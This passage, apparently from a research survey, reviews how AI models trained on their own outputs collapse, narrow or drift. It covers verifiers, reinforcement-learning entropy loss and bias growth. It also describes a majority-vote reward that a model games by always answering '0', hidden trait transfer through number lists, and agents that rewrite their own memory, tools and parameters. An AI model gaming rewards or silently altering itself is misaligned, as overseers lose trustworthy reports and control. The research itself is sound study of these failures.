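Yi and colleagues studied what happens over many rounds, using the same kind of linear regression that researchers have used to analyze accumulated data. In their theory, the verifier has its own estimate of the correct line and accepts any data point close enough to it. In each round, the model generates points from its current line, the verifier filters them, and the model fits a new line to the points that remain.

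If the number of accepted points keeps growing, the model's line provably converges to the verifier's estimate. Without a verifier, the loop gain is 1. Filtering lowers the gain and makes the verifier's estimate the fixed point. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the fixed point.

If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model can get better and then worse. Suppose the correct slope is 1.0, the model starts at 1.5, the verifier's estimate is 0.8, and each round removes 30% of the distance between the model and the verifier. The model's slope goes from 1.5 to 1.29, 1.14, 1.04, 0.97 and 0.92, and continues towards 0.8. Its error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.03 by the fourth round, then grows towards 0.2. A developer who checked only the first four rounds would have good reason to continue and would end up with a worse model.

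In this theory, the outside information is the verifier's estimate, and the loop can't end up more accurate than that estimate, just as a thermostat with a faulty sensor can't control the temperature more accurately than the sensor measures it.

Yi and colleagues tested this with a model that generated images of handwritten digits. They trained it on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on generated images that a verifier had selected. The strongest verifier was trained on 60,000 real images. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. The retrained model scored 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained directly on all 60,000 images.

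This is impressive for a model that started with 500 images, but its improvement relied on information from the other 59,500, which reached it through the verifier's choices. Verifiers trained on less real data produced smaller gains, and with some of them quality stopped improving early or got worse.

The researchers found a similar result with text when they had a 135-million-parameter language model summarize news articles for 15 rounds. In each round, they kept for training only the one-eighth of summaries that best matched the dataset's reference summaries. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while an unfiltered loop made no meaningful progress. The researchers used the reference summaries to choose which generated summaries went into the later training sets, but didn't include the references themselves.

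A loop can therefore run entirely on generated text and still receive outside information. These experiments used "no outside data" in the sense that nobody added outside examples to the training set, but outside information still influenced it.

A verifier that has seen only a small, unrepresentative part of the data can do harm for the same reason. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) examine such verifiers in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, and mention groups of healthcare organizations that hold their data separately. A hospital with few elderly patients, for instance, might reject realistic records of elderly patients because they look unusual.

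### Correcting outputs instead of rejecting them

A loop can also repair its bad outputs. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, analyze a correction that moves the model's output towards the output of the best possible model of its kind:

corrected output = (model's output + *γ* × best model's output) / (1 + *γ*)

Each "output" here means a whole probability distribution, and *γ* is the strength of the correction. At *γ* = 0, the correction has no effect. At *γ* = 1, the result is an even mixture of the two distributions, and as *γ* grows, the result approaches the best model's distribution.

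Their loop also keeps all of its original outside data and fine-tunes each model on that data plus the corrected output. Let *λ* be the amount of generated data relative to outside data. In the simplest case, where the best model matches reality exactly, they prove that each round multiplies a deviation by at most

*λ* / ((1 − *λ*)(1 + *γ*))

plus some error from finite data and imperfect training. If there are 40 generated examples for every 100 outside ones, this factor is 0.67 without correction and 0.33 with *γ* = 1. After ten rounds, the original deviation has shrunk to at most 1.7% of its size without correction and 0.002% with it.

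This assumption is very strong because the correction uses the best possible model, which is what training is meant to find. Anyone who had that model wouldn't need the loop, so in practice a developer has to find a substitute.

Gillman and colleagues trained a model to generate human movements from text descriptions. A second model corrected these movements by imitating them inside a physics simulator, which made them physically plausible. After 50 rounds without correction, the generated movements no longer matched the descriptions or obeyed the laws of physics. With correction, the model avoided collapse and produced high-quality movements, even when trained on as much generated data as outside data.

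That last result goes beyond what the theorem guarantees, because the theorem always requires less generated data than outside data. It is encouraging evidence that correction can work under harder conditions, but the loop also had its original data in every round, so the result can't be attributed to the simulator alone. Although the title calls the loops "self-correcting", the knowledge of physics came from the people who programmed the simulator.

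A simulator also misses some errors. It can stop a foot from passing through the floor, but it can't detect that a person is walking when the description is of a wave. Information about which movements match which descriptions has to come from the original data, which pairs the two.

### Can a model rely on its own confidence?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for self-gates in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*. They prove that a model can prevent collapse by filtering its output according to its own confidence, without outside validation, even if all of its training data is synthetic.

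A loop that filters its own output by confidence can still depend on outside information. The filter can reduce errors only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right, and the first model can learn that connection from its original training data. The outside information is then already in the model when the loop starts, and the filter helps to preserve it.

Preventing collapse in this way is different from learning something new. If the first model has never encountered a fact, its confidence doesn't indicate whether a statement of that fact is true. A confidence filter might help a model give its best answer more consistently, but it can't replace a source of information the model lacks.

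Confidence may also be unrelated to accuracy, as it largely was in the eigenvalue experiment, where choosing the most probable of 50 candidates was slightly worse than greedy decoding. Song and colleagues also filtered by confidence, using a perplexity gate, but all four of their models still declined, although their training procedure makes this result hard to interpret.

Even if the connection holds at first, it may weaken as the loop continues. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) notes that self-training has long been known to make models overconfident, because they learn from their own guesses as if they were correct. A model that became equally confident in all its outputs would accept them all at the same rate, so its self-gate would have the same effect as no gate.

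Fu and colleagues' result shows that a self-gate can work under certain conditions. The experiments with code models are too noisy to show whether real language models continue to meet those conditions after many rounds.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* describes almost the opposite approach, a training method by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues that ignores tokens the model already predicts with high confidence. With this method, a loop tolerated 2.3 times as much generated data before it collapsed. Keeping confident answers may remove errors, whereas ignoring confident tokens addresses a different risk by preventing common patterns from becoming even more common.

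### A gate that removes errors can still narrow the output

A gate rarely selects for correctness alone. For example, people may choose the pictures they like best or the clearest of several explanations. Repeated selection affects matters of taste in the same way as errors, by making whatever the gate selects for more common each round.

Suppose that a model can prove a theorem in two ways, one algebraic and one geometric, and uses each one half the time. Both proofs are correct, but the gate accepts 90% of the algebraic proofs and 80% of the geometric ones, perhaps because the reviewers find algebra easier to check. Each round multiplies the ratio of algebraic to geometric proofs by 1.125. The algebraic share rises to 76% after ten rounds, 91% after twenty and 99% after forty, so the model almost completely loses the geometric method even though it never makes a mistake.

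Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that repeatedly retraining a model on its own curated output maximizes the average reward, even though nobody explicitly trains the model to do so. "Curated" means that people, or a reward that stands in for their preferences, choose which generated outputs to keep. As Yi and colleagues summarize the result, the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward, so diversity collapses.

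After *n* rounds of gated training with the same gate, an output's share is proportional to its original probability times its acceptance rate to the power *n*. Given enough rounds, an output with even a slightly higher acceptance rate than another will therefore far outnumber it. Outputs tied for the highest rate keep their relative shares in theory, but with finite samples, chance will gradually eliminate some of them too.

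Reinforcement learning raises a related problem, with a reward in place of the gate. As with the image models that favored typical pictures, more data doesn't slow the narrowing of the model's outputs. The narrowing is hard to recognize as a failure because the average reward keeps improving.

Mixing in outside data can stop the loop from narrowing completely, but it takes a substantial amount to keep the two methods anywhere near equal. Suppose 10% of each training set in the example consists of outside proofs, split evenly between the two methods, and the rest comes through the gate. The algebraic share then settles at 71% instead of 100%. With 1% outside data, it settles at 96%.

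A developer can also design the gate to protect variety. When Yi and colleagues filtered their handwritten digits, they kept the best 10% of each digit separately, so that digits that were easier to draw couldn't crowd out the others. This kept the digits balanced but didn't protect the variety of styles within each one. Yi and colleagues say their verifier still rejected less common kinds of images too often.

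Quotas like these protect only the categories the developer has thought of. In the two-proof example, someone would have to notice that there were two methods before setting a quota for each.

The compile gate may also have made the output of Song and colleagues' models less varied. In the first round, all four models fitted the compile-gated programs more closely than the unfiltered ones. For StarCoder2, the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data, was 0.048 with the gate and 0.201 without it. Less varied programs would be easier to predict, but so would programs without syntax errors, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

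Human curators are not always an independent check either. Ferbach and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed, but people may come to like what they often see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyzes loops in which people's preferences and the model change together, and warns that preferences can drift and diversity can collapse. Approval could then keep rising partly because people's standards had moved towards the model's output.

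In that situation, the choice of outside data matters as much as the amount. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* proposes a method for choosing both to steer the loop towards a chosen equilibrium, and tests it on small image and text models. The method can help a developer reach an equilibrium, but someone still has to decide which equilibrium would be good.

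## Does reinforcement learning on a model's own answers narrow them?

Reinforcement learning scores each output, whereas a gate only accepts or rejects it. Training makes answers that score above the average for their question more probable and the others less probable, and the updated model then generates the next batch. A run is therefore a self-training loop with very short rounds, repeated hundreds or thousands of times, so even a slight tendency to narrow the model's answers can add up.

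### Why entropy falls

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%. A and B are both right and get a reward of 1, while C is wrong and gets 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage (reward minus average) of 0.2, and C has −0.8. In 100 samples, A gets 60 upward pushes of 0.2, or 12 in total, while B gets 20, or 4 in total. A's lead over B grows because the model already produces A more often, even though B is just as good.

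Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained the model without tokens from below-average answers, and at 0.88 when they instead left out tokens from above-average answers. Most of the narrowing therefore came from rewarding good answers rather than discouraging bad ones. Mathematics scores were almost the same in the two runs.

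The best-known result on this loss is a formula from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025):

*R* = *b* − *a* × e^*H*

Here *R* is the model's test score, *H* is its entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The quantity e^*H* is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, a model scores about 0.26 when its entropy is 1, 0.47 when it is 0.5, and 0.6 when it is zero. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the model's maximum score is *b* − *a*.

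Cui and colleagues ran three training algorithms on eleven open models from four families, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

The formula describes runs in which nobody intervenes, so it doesn't show that every model must lose entropy to score better. When Jin and colleagues added a control that held entropy near its starting level, their model scored 34.0% on the 2024 AIME contest, compared with 31.4% without the control. Cui and colleagues' own remedies also kept entropy up while improving scores, which is impossible under the formula with its original constants.

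Losing entropy also makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are right. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap. The model's confidence would therefore work less well as a self-gate after training.

### What a reference model holds in place

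Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a constant, *β*, times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference's. In the most common version, the distribution that best balances reward against penalty is

best probability = reference probability × exp(reward / *β*) / *Z*

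where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers by dividing one probability by the other, which removes *Z*:

odds after training = reference odds × exp(reward gap / *β*)

If two answers earn the same reward, the penalty preserves their odds relative to each other. Two proofs that start as 80% and 20% of the correct proofs should end with the same shares, whatever *β* is.

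A small difference in reward matters much more. With *β* = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward proof by e, or about 2.7. If that is the 80% proof, it rises to 92%. If it is the other one, the 80% proof falls to about 60%. GX-Chen and colleagues note that *β* is commonly as low as 0.001, and then the same gap multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with such a penalty, every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But a probability above zero can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, and in practice the model would never give an answer that unlikely.

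The formula gives the ideal end of training, which real runs can fail to reach. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer randomly with 1 or 2 and rewarded both answers equally. With the ordinary method, all but one of the runs ended up always producing the same number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favored. The runs that settled on 2 can't have followed the formula, so chance in the sampling probably played a part, as it does when a loop loses rare outcomes.

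The reference model also has to stay the same. If a developer makes each trained model the reference for the next run, the factor applies again in each run. With *β* = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.1, the odds grow about 148-fold over five runs. Repeated gating has the same effect, with the acceptance rate in place of exp(reward / *β*).

### Rewards that the model cannot move

The most successful systems trained in this kind of loop learned to play games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won. The rules stayed the same as AlphaZero improved, but its opponent improved too, so it continued to face games it could lose.

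Self-play with language models needs a substitute for the rules of a game. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which one model writes both the problems and the solutions. The reward compares each solution with a reference answer, so much depends on where that answer comes from. In a 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues, a model invents programming problems of suitable difficulty and tries to solve them, and a program runs the code to check the results. A formal proof checker could do the same for mathematics, since it accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

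A system called SeRL also generates its own tasks but, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewards solutions for agreeing with the model's other solutions. It can therefore reward an error that the model makes consistently.

Even a perfect checker checks only the solutions, so a model that kept inventing the same kind of problem would still receive full reward for each correct solution. A system that sets its own tasks therefore also needs a way to keep them varied.

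### Rewards from the model's own votes

Agreement among a model's answers is an attractive substitute for an answer key because it often indicates the right answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the standard argument that if each answer independently has a better than even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. With 101 answers, the vote is right about 98% of the time if each answer has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance and all the wrong answers agree.

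A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. Accuracy improves on questions where the right answer is already the most common but not yet dominant. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three different wrong ones 20% of the time each, training can raise the right answer to 100%. If the answer it gives 40% of the time is wrong, training pushes the model towards always giving that wrong answer.

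Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 answers per problem and no answer key. They trained the model separately on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. At its peak, each run roughly doubled the starting model's score. On two of the training sets, the method's peak matched that of ordinary training with correct answers.

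On the third and hardest set, about 17,000 problems called DAPO, the score peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. With training on correct answers, the score kept improving gradually. The model's reward for agreement jumped just as its accuracy fell. After the collapse, it wrote what looked like random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The tokens had very high entropy while the final answers had almost none, so a developer who monitored only token entropy could have missed the failure.

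*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a 3-billion-parameter model trained by majority vote was asked for the mass of sugar in a solution and the top speed of a wheel. The model worked out both correctly in its reasoning (the sugar weighs 68.4 grams), then gave "0" as its final answer to both. It earned full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0.

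This state is very stable because the loop corrects deviations from it, even when the deviation is the right answer. Suppose 31 of 32 answers are 0 and the other is the correct answer, 68.4. The average reward is about 0.97 and the correct answer earns none, so its advantage is about −0.97 and training makes it less likely.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

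- They stopped training at the peak, which they located with correct answers for just 1% of the DAPO problems.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which let the model go on improving through three passes over the data. Choosing problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed worked, so this needed no answer key.

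The success of the frozen answers suggests that much of the gain comes from the original model's votes, and that updating the votes mainly adds risk. A test on small problem sets is consistent with this: after training on the test problems without their answers, the model did only slightly better than a simple vote by the original model.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) also rewards agreement across rephrased versions of each question. Its accuracy stayed stable on three models whose accuracy fell sharply under ordinary majority voting, but a bias towards one answer can survive rephrasing. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) excludes the final answer's tokens from the training update, so that the model can't earn more reward just by learning to write "0". The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this prevents collapse to a single answer. However, the majority can still be wrong, and the model could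 get better at reasoning its way to that wrong answer.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Even with a reliable answer key, reinforcement learning may only teach a model to make better use of what it can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@*k*, a measure that counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's *k* attempts is right.

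Training can improve a model's pass@1 and worsen its pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 60% but reduces B to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but their starting models overtook them as *k* grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts at each problem. The starting models were also already fairly likely to produce the trained models' reasoning, which suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more common.

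With 256 attempts at a problem that has a numerical answer, a model may get it right by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The starting model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

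Jin and colleagues' results are less one-sided. With 64 attempts, their untrained model solved an average of 68.4% of the problems on five mathematics benchmarks, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to between 71.3% and 74.4%, depending on how many updates they made per batch. On programming and instruction-following, which weren't part of the training, the average fell from 55.3% to about 53%. The programming score rose by three to four points, so the loss was all in instruction-following. The untrained model might still overtake the trained one in mathematics with more than 64 attempts, but these figures don't suggest a general loss of mathematical ability.

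Other papers dispute the conclusion more directly. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) gives extra credit at tokens where the model is uncertain, to encourage longer reasoning, and reports better pass@*k* even at very large *k*. When Jin and colleagues tried the method, it worsened the loss of entropy and didn't improve the 64-attempt score. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues about training that follows a curriculum.

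A curriculum that starts with easier problems could plausibly let reinforcement learning reach solutions that the starting model would almost never find. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training samples 320 answers to it, there is only a 3% chance that even one is right, so there is usually no correct answer to reinforce. Easier problems might teach the model a step that raises its success rate on the harder one to 1 in 100, and then 320 samples would include about three right answers.

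Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts counts as having the ability if *k*, the number of attempts allowed, is large enough, but it will almost always fail a user who asks only once. Yue and colleagues make a good case that the training they studied mostly sharpened existing abilities and sometimes narrowed them. However, they tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they suggest that longer training and better exploration might produce new abilities.

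### Do different models give the same answers?

A model's narrowness matters less if other models are narrow in different ways. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. It reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one about rivers and the other about weavers, and warned of a long-term threat to human creativity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. A weaver appeared in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many other images were rarer. A river appeared in 90.2% of the responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models.

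The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but 80% to 90% of answers from dozens of models still used the same image, and that much agreement needs explaining. Schaeffer and colleagues have stronger objections to treating this agreement as typical, since time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues also question how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. Both teams used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and counted a similarity score above 0.8 as convergence. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which usually score low. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas, because they responded to the same prompt. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two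 to three times as often, so sharing a prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected human answers, and people might also compare time to a river more often than to anything else.

Reinforcement learning may not be the cause either. These models learned from much of the same writing, in which time and rivers often appear together. Telling the explanations apart would require running the same test on each model before and after reinforcement learning.

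### What keeps answers varied, and at what cost

Jin and colleagues compared several remedies on the same model, training it on mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of answers that were right and the percentage of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. "Other tasks" are programming and instruction-following.

| Training | Final entropy | Math, right | Math, solved in 64 | Other tasks, right | Other tasks, solved in 64 |
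|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 55.3 |
| Ordinary, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| Ordinary, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 19.0 | 53.2 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.31 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 | 51.1 |
| Asymmetric clipping | 0.54 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 18.6 | 49.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 19.5 | 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 19.2 | 51.6 |

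An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its choices open. A fixed bonus is hard to set, because a small one has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise sharply. The adaptive version switches on and grows when entropy falls below a chosen level, then shrinks once entropy recovers. It improved the 64-attempt score in mathematics by 2.5 points over ordinary training with four updates.

Asymmetric clipping changes a limit on how far training can push a token's probability before the model writes a new batch. With the usual limit of 20%, training stops pushing up a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%, whereas one that starts at 60% can go up to 72%. Raising only the upper limit, to 28%, lets training increase the probability of rewarded rare tokens further. This method kept the most entropy of those in the table, but it doesn't hold entropy at a target level, so entropy can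 drift.

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrict updates for the few tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. The project's page in a training library, verl's *Recipe* (2025), reports that KL-Cov raised the average score from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Jin and colleagues didn't reproduce the gain in average accuracy with a different 7-billion-parameter model, but both methods improved that model's 64-attempt score.

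Making one update per batch did about as well as most of the special methods. Every remedy in the table was less accurate on the other tasks than ordinary training with four updates. The differences between remedies are mostly small. Two of the five mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem on either adds 0.7 points to the average.

Giving rare correct answers a bonus deals with the imbalance that the reference penalty preserves. GX-Chen and colleagues set the bonus at *β* times the natural logarithm of how many times rarer a good answer is than the most common good answer. With *β* = 0.1, the 20% proof gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, over the 80% proof, which makes the best split 50 to 50. In many of the runs where the model had to produce 1 or 2, it learned with this bonus to give both almost equally often.

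On open-ended chat, a small model trained this way gave between 4.1 and 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 4.0 for GRPO, a standard method. It also scored higher with a judge not used in training. However, one measure of variety in meaning stayed below the untrained model's level. The bonus also depends on an accurate judge, because a rare but bad answer gets the bonus too if the judge rates it highly.

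*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability. The model should then give each answer in proportion to its reward, so rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 lead to shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. But if one excellent answer earns 1 and 100 poor ones earn 0.1 each, the poor ones would together get 91% of the probability.

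Another approach scores a set of answers together, for example by giving a reward if at least one of eight is right. If the model solves a problem half the time, eight attempts almost always include a correct answer, so making its usual solution more common adds little reward. Training shifts to problems the model rarely solves. This removes some of the pressure to narrow but doesn't directly reward different solutions, so eight identical correct proofs get the same reward as eight different ones.

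The easiest remedy is to ask for several options, which requires no training. Jiang and colleagues had concluded that models need changes in training, after a sampling method meant to increase variety made little difference, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity. In their metaphor data, the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor had variety equivalent to 1.9 equally common images. Including the 132 answers that offered a choice raised this to 6.2, although those answers came mostly from five of the 15 models. Someone still has to read the options and choose, and if people usually pick the river metaphor, training on their choices will make it even more common.

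## Do a model's values survive repeated self-training?

A model in a feedback loop can stay accurate and keep its output varied while its conduct changes, such as which requests it refuses or how fairly it treats men and women. Researchers have studied three routes for this value drift. A bias can grow when models learn from a biased model's output. A trait can pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, can also change its own conduct by rewriting its memory, tools or parameters.

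### Biases that grow

Suppose that 80% of the nurses in a set of biographies are women. A model that learns this share and samples at a temperature of 1 will make about 80% of its nurses women, so the next model, trained on its output, learns the same share. If the model always picks the more probable gender, every nurse is a woman after one round. At a temperature of 0.9, the share rises to 82% after one round, 91% after five and 98% after ten. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) similarly conclude in *Data Feedback Loops* that the growth of bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

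In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested chains of image classifiers, each trained on the previous one's labels. They colored pictures of digits to create a majority and a minority group, and the classifiers sorted the digits into those below 5 and the rest. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On one of the two sets of digits, the gaps between the groups in favorable labels and in error rates each grew by about 0.2, where 1 is the largest possible gap.

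In a second design, image generators were also trained on pictures from earlier generators. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifiers predicted whether a face was labeled "attractive", and gender defined the two groups. Accuracy fell by 15%, and the minority group disappeared from the generated pictures.

The drift was hard to predict. The majority group came to dominate the CelebA pictures, but most of its faces ended up in the unfavorable class, unlike in the original data. In another face dataset, the pictures deteriorated but the groups' shares held steady. Comparing each classifier only with its predecessor would have hidden the damage, because that comparison showed nearly 100% accuracy and no gap in error rates.

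Wyllie and colleagues reduced the harm by choosing training batches in which each combination of group and class was about equally common. This correction relies on a fixed classifier to identify the groups, and on people to decide that equal shares are the right target. In one digit experiment, the gap in favorable labels kept shrinking after generation 15 while the gap in error rates grew, so whether the correction was helping depended on the definition of fairness.

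In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) looked for the same effect in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then went through five rounds of writing new biographies and training on them. In the "seeded" version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, and in the "few-shot" version, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples.

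The researchers measured bias by having the model choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician, and comparing its success rates for men and women. The table gives their index of the gap, which is zero when the rates are equal. It also gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing would score about 25%.

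| Round | Gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that unfairness grows before a model seriously deteriorates in other ways. The first seeded round supports this, since the gap widened while the MMLU score barely changed. But the gap grew most in round 4, when the model had already lost much of its general knowledge. The researchers also note that perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only mean that the generated text was becoming easier to predict.

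The few-shot gap returned almost to its starting value, but the model didn't necessarily become fairer. Its success rate at identifying professions fell from 80% to 72%. A completely collapsed model that guessed at random would be wrong equally often for men and women, so it could get a perfect score on this index.

Starting every round from the same earlier model didn't prevent the bias either. After five such rounds, the gap was 17.9 with seeded text and 18.9 with few-shot text. The generated biographies passed on the bias even when the parameters didn't carry over. The study covers only one small model and one kind of bias, in English.

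### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a list of numbers can pass on a preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. A developer could look for bias in generated biographies, but would have little chance of finding a preference for wolves in such a list.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of them. Then they asked the student questions such as what its favorite animal was. In one setting, a student trained on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the original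 model.

The effect seems to require that teacher and student start from the same base model. Xie and Hu report that Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer when the base models differed. This requirement gives little protection in a self-training loop, because the successor often starts from the same base model as its predecessor.

One explanation, which Nief and colleagues credit to Zur and colleagues, is that a model's preferences for different tokens are entangled. Making the model favor "wolf" also slightly changes which numbers it favors. A student with the same starting parameters can match those numbers through a similar change, which makes it favor "wolf" too. In another model, the same numbers might have no connection with wolves. Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer depends on tokens where teacher and student make different predictions, and disappears if training ignores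 those tokens.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the method of fine-tuning. They used LoRA, a cheap method that freezes a matrix of the model's weights, *W*₀, and learns a correction to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *α* controls the strength of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how many independent directions the correction can use. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction requires learning 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

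The wolf preference was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The transfer disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The preference also depended on the opening instructions. At rank 32, it dropped from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers left out the instructions that the student had seen in training. At rank 8, it reached 97.9% when the instructions in both training and testing identified the model as ChatGPT.

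Subliminal learning is therefore less of a worry for loops that retrain all the weights, at least in small open models. It may still matter in commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

These experiments also cover only one transfer from teacher to student, and Xie and Hu consider it an open question whether traits last over several. If each student passed on half of its extra preference, a rise of 40 percentage points would shrink to about one point after five more transfers. A trait could grow instead if it made a model's outputs more likely to be selected as training data, as flattery might when users choose which answers to keep.

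### Agents that rewrite themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied four things an agent can change about itself: its parameters, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

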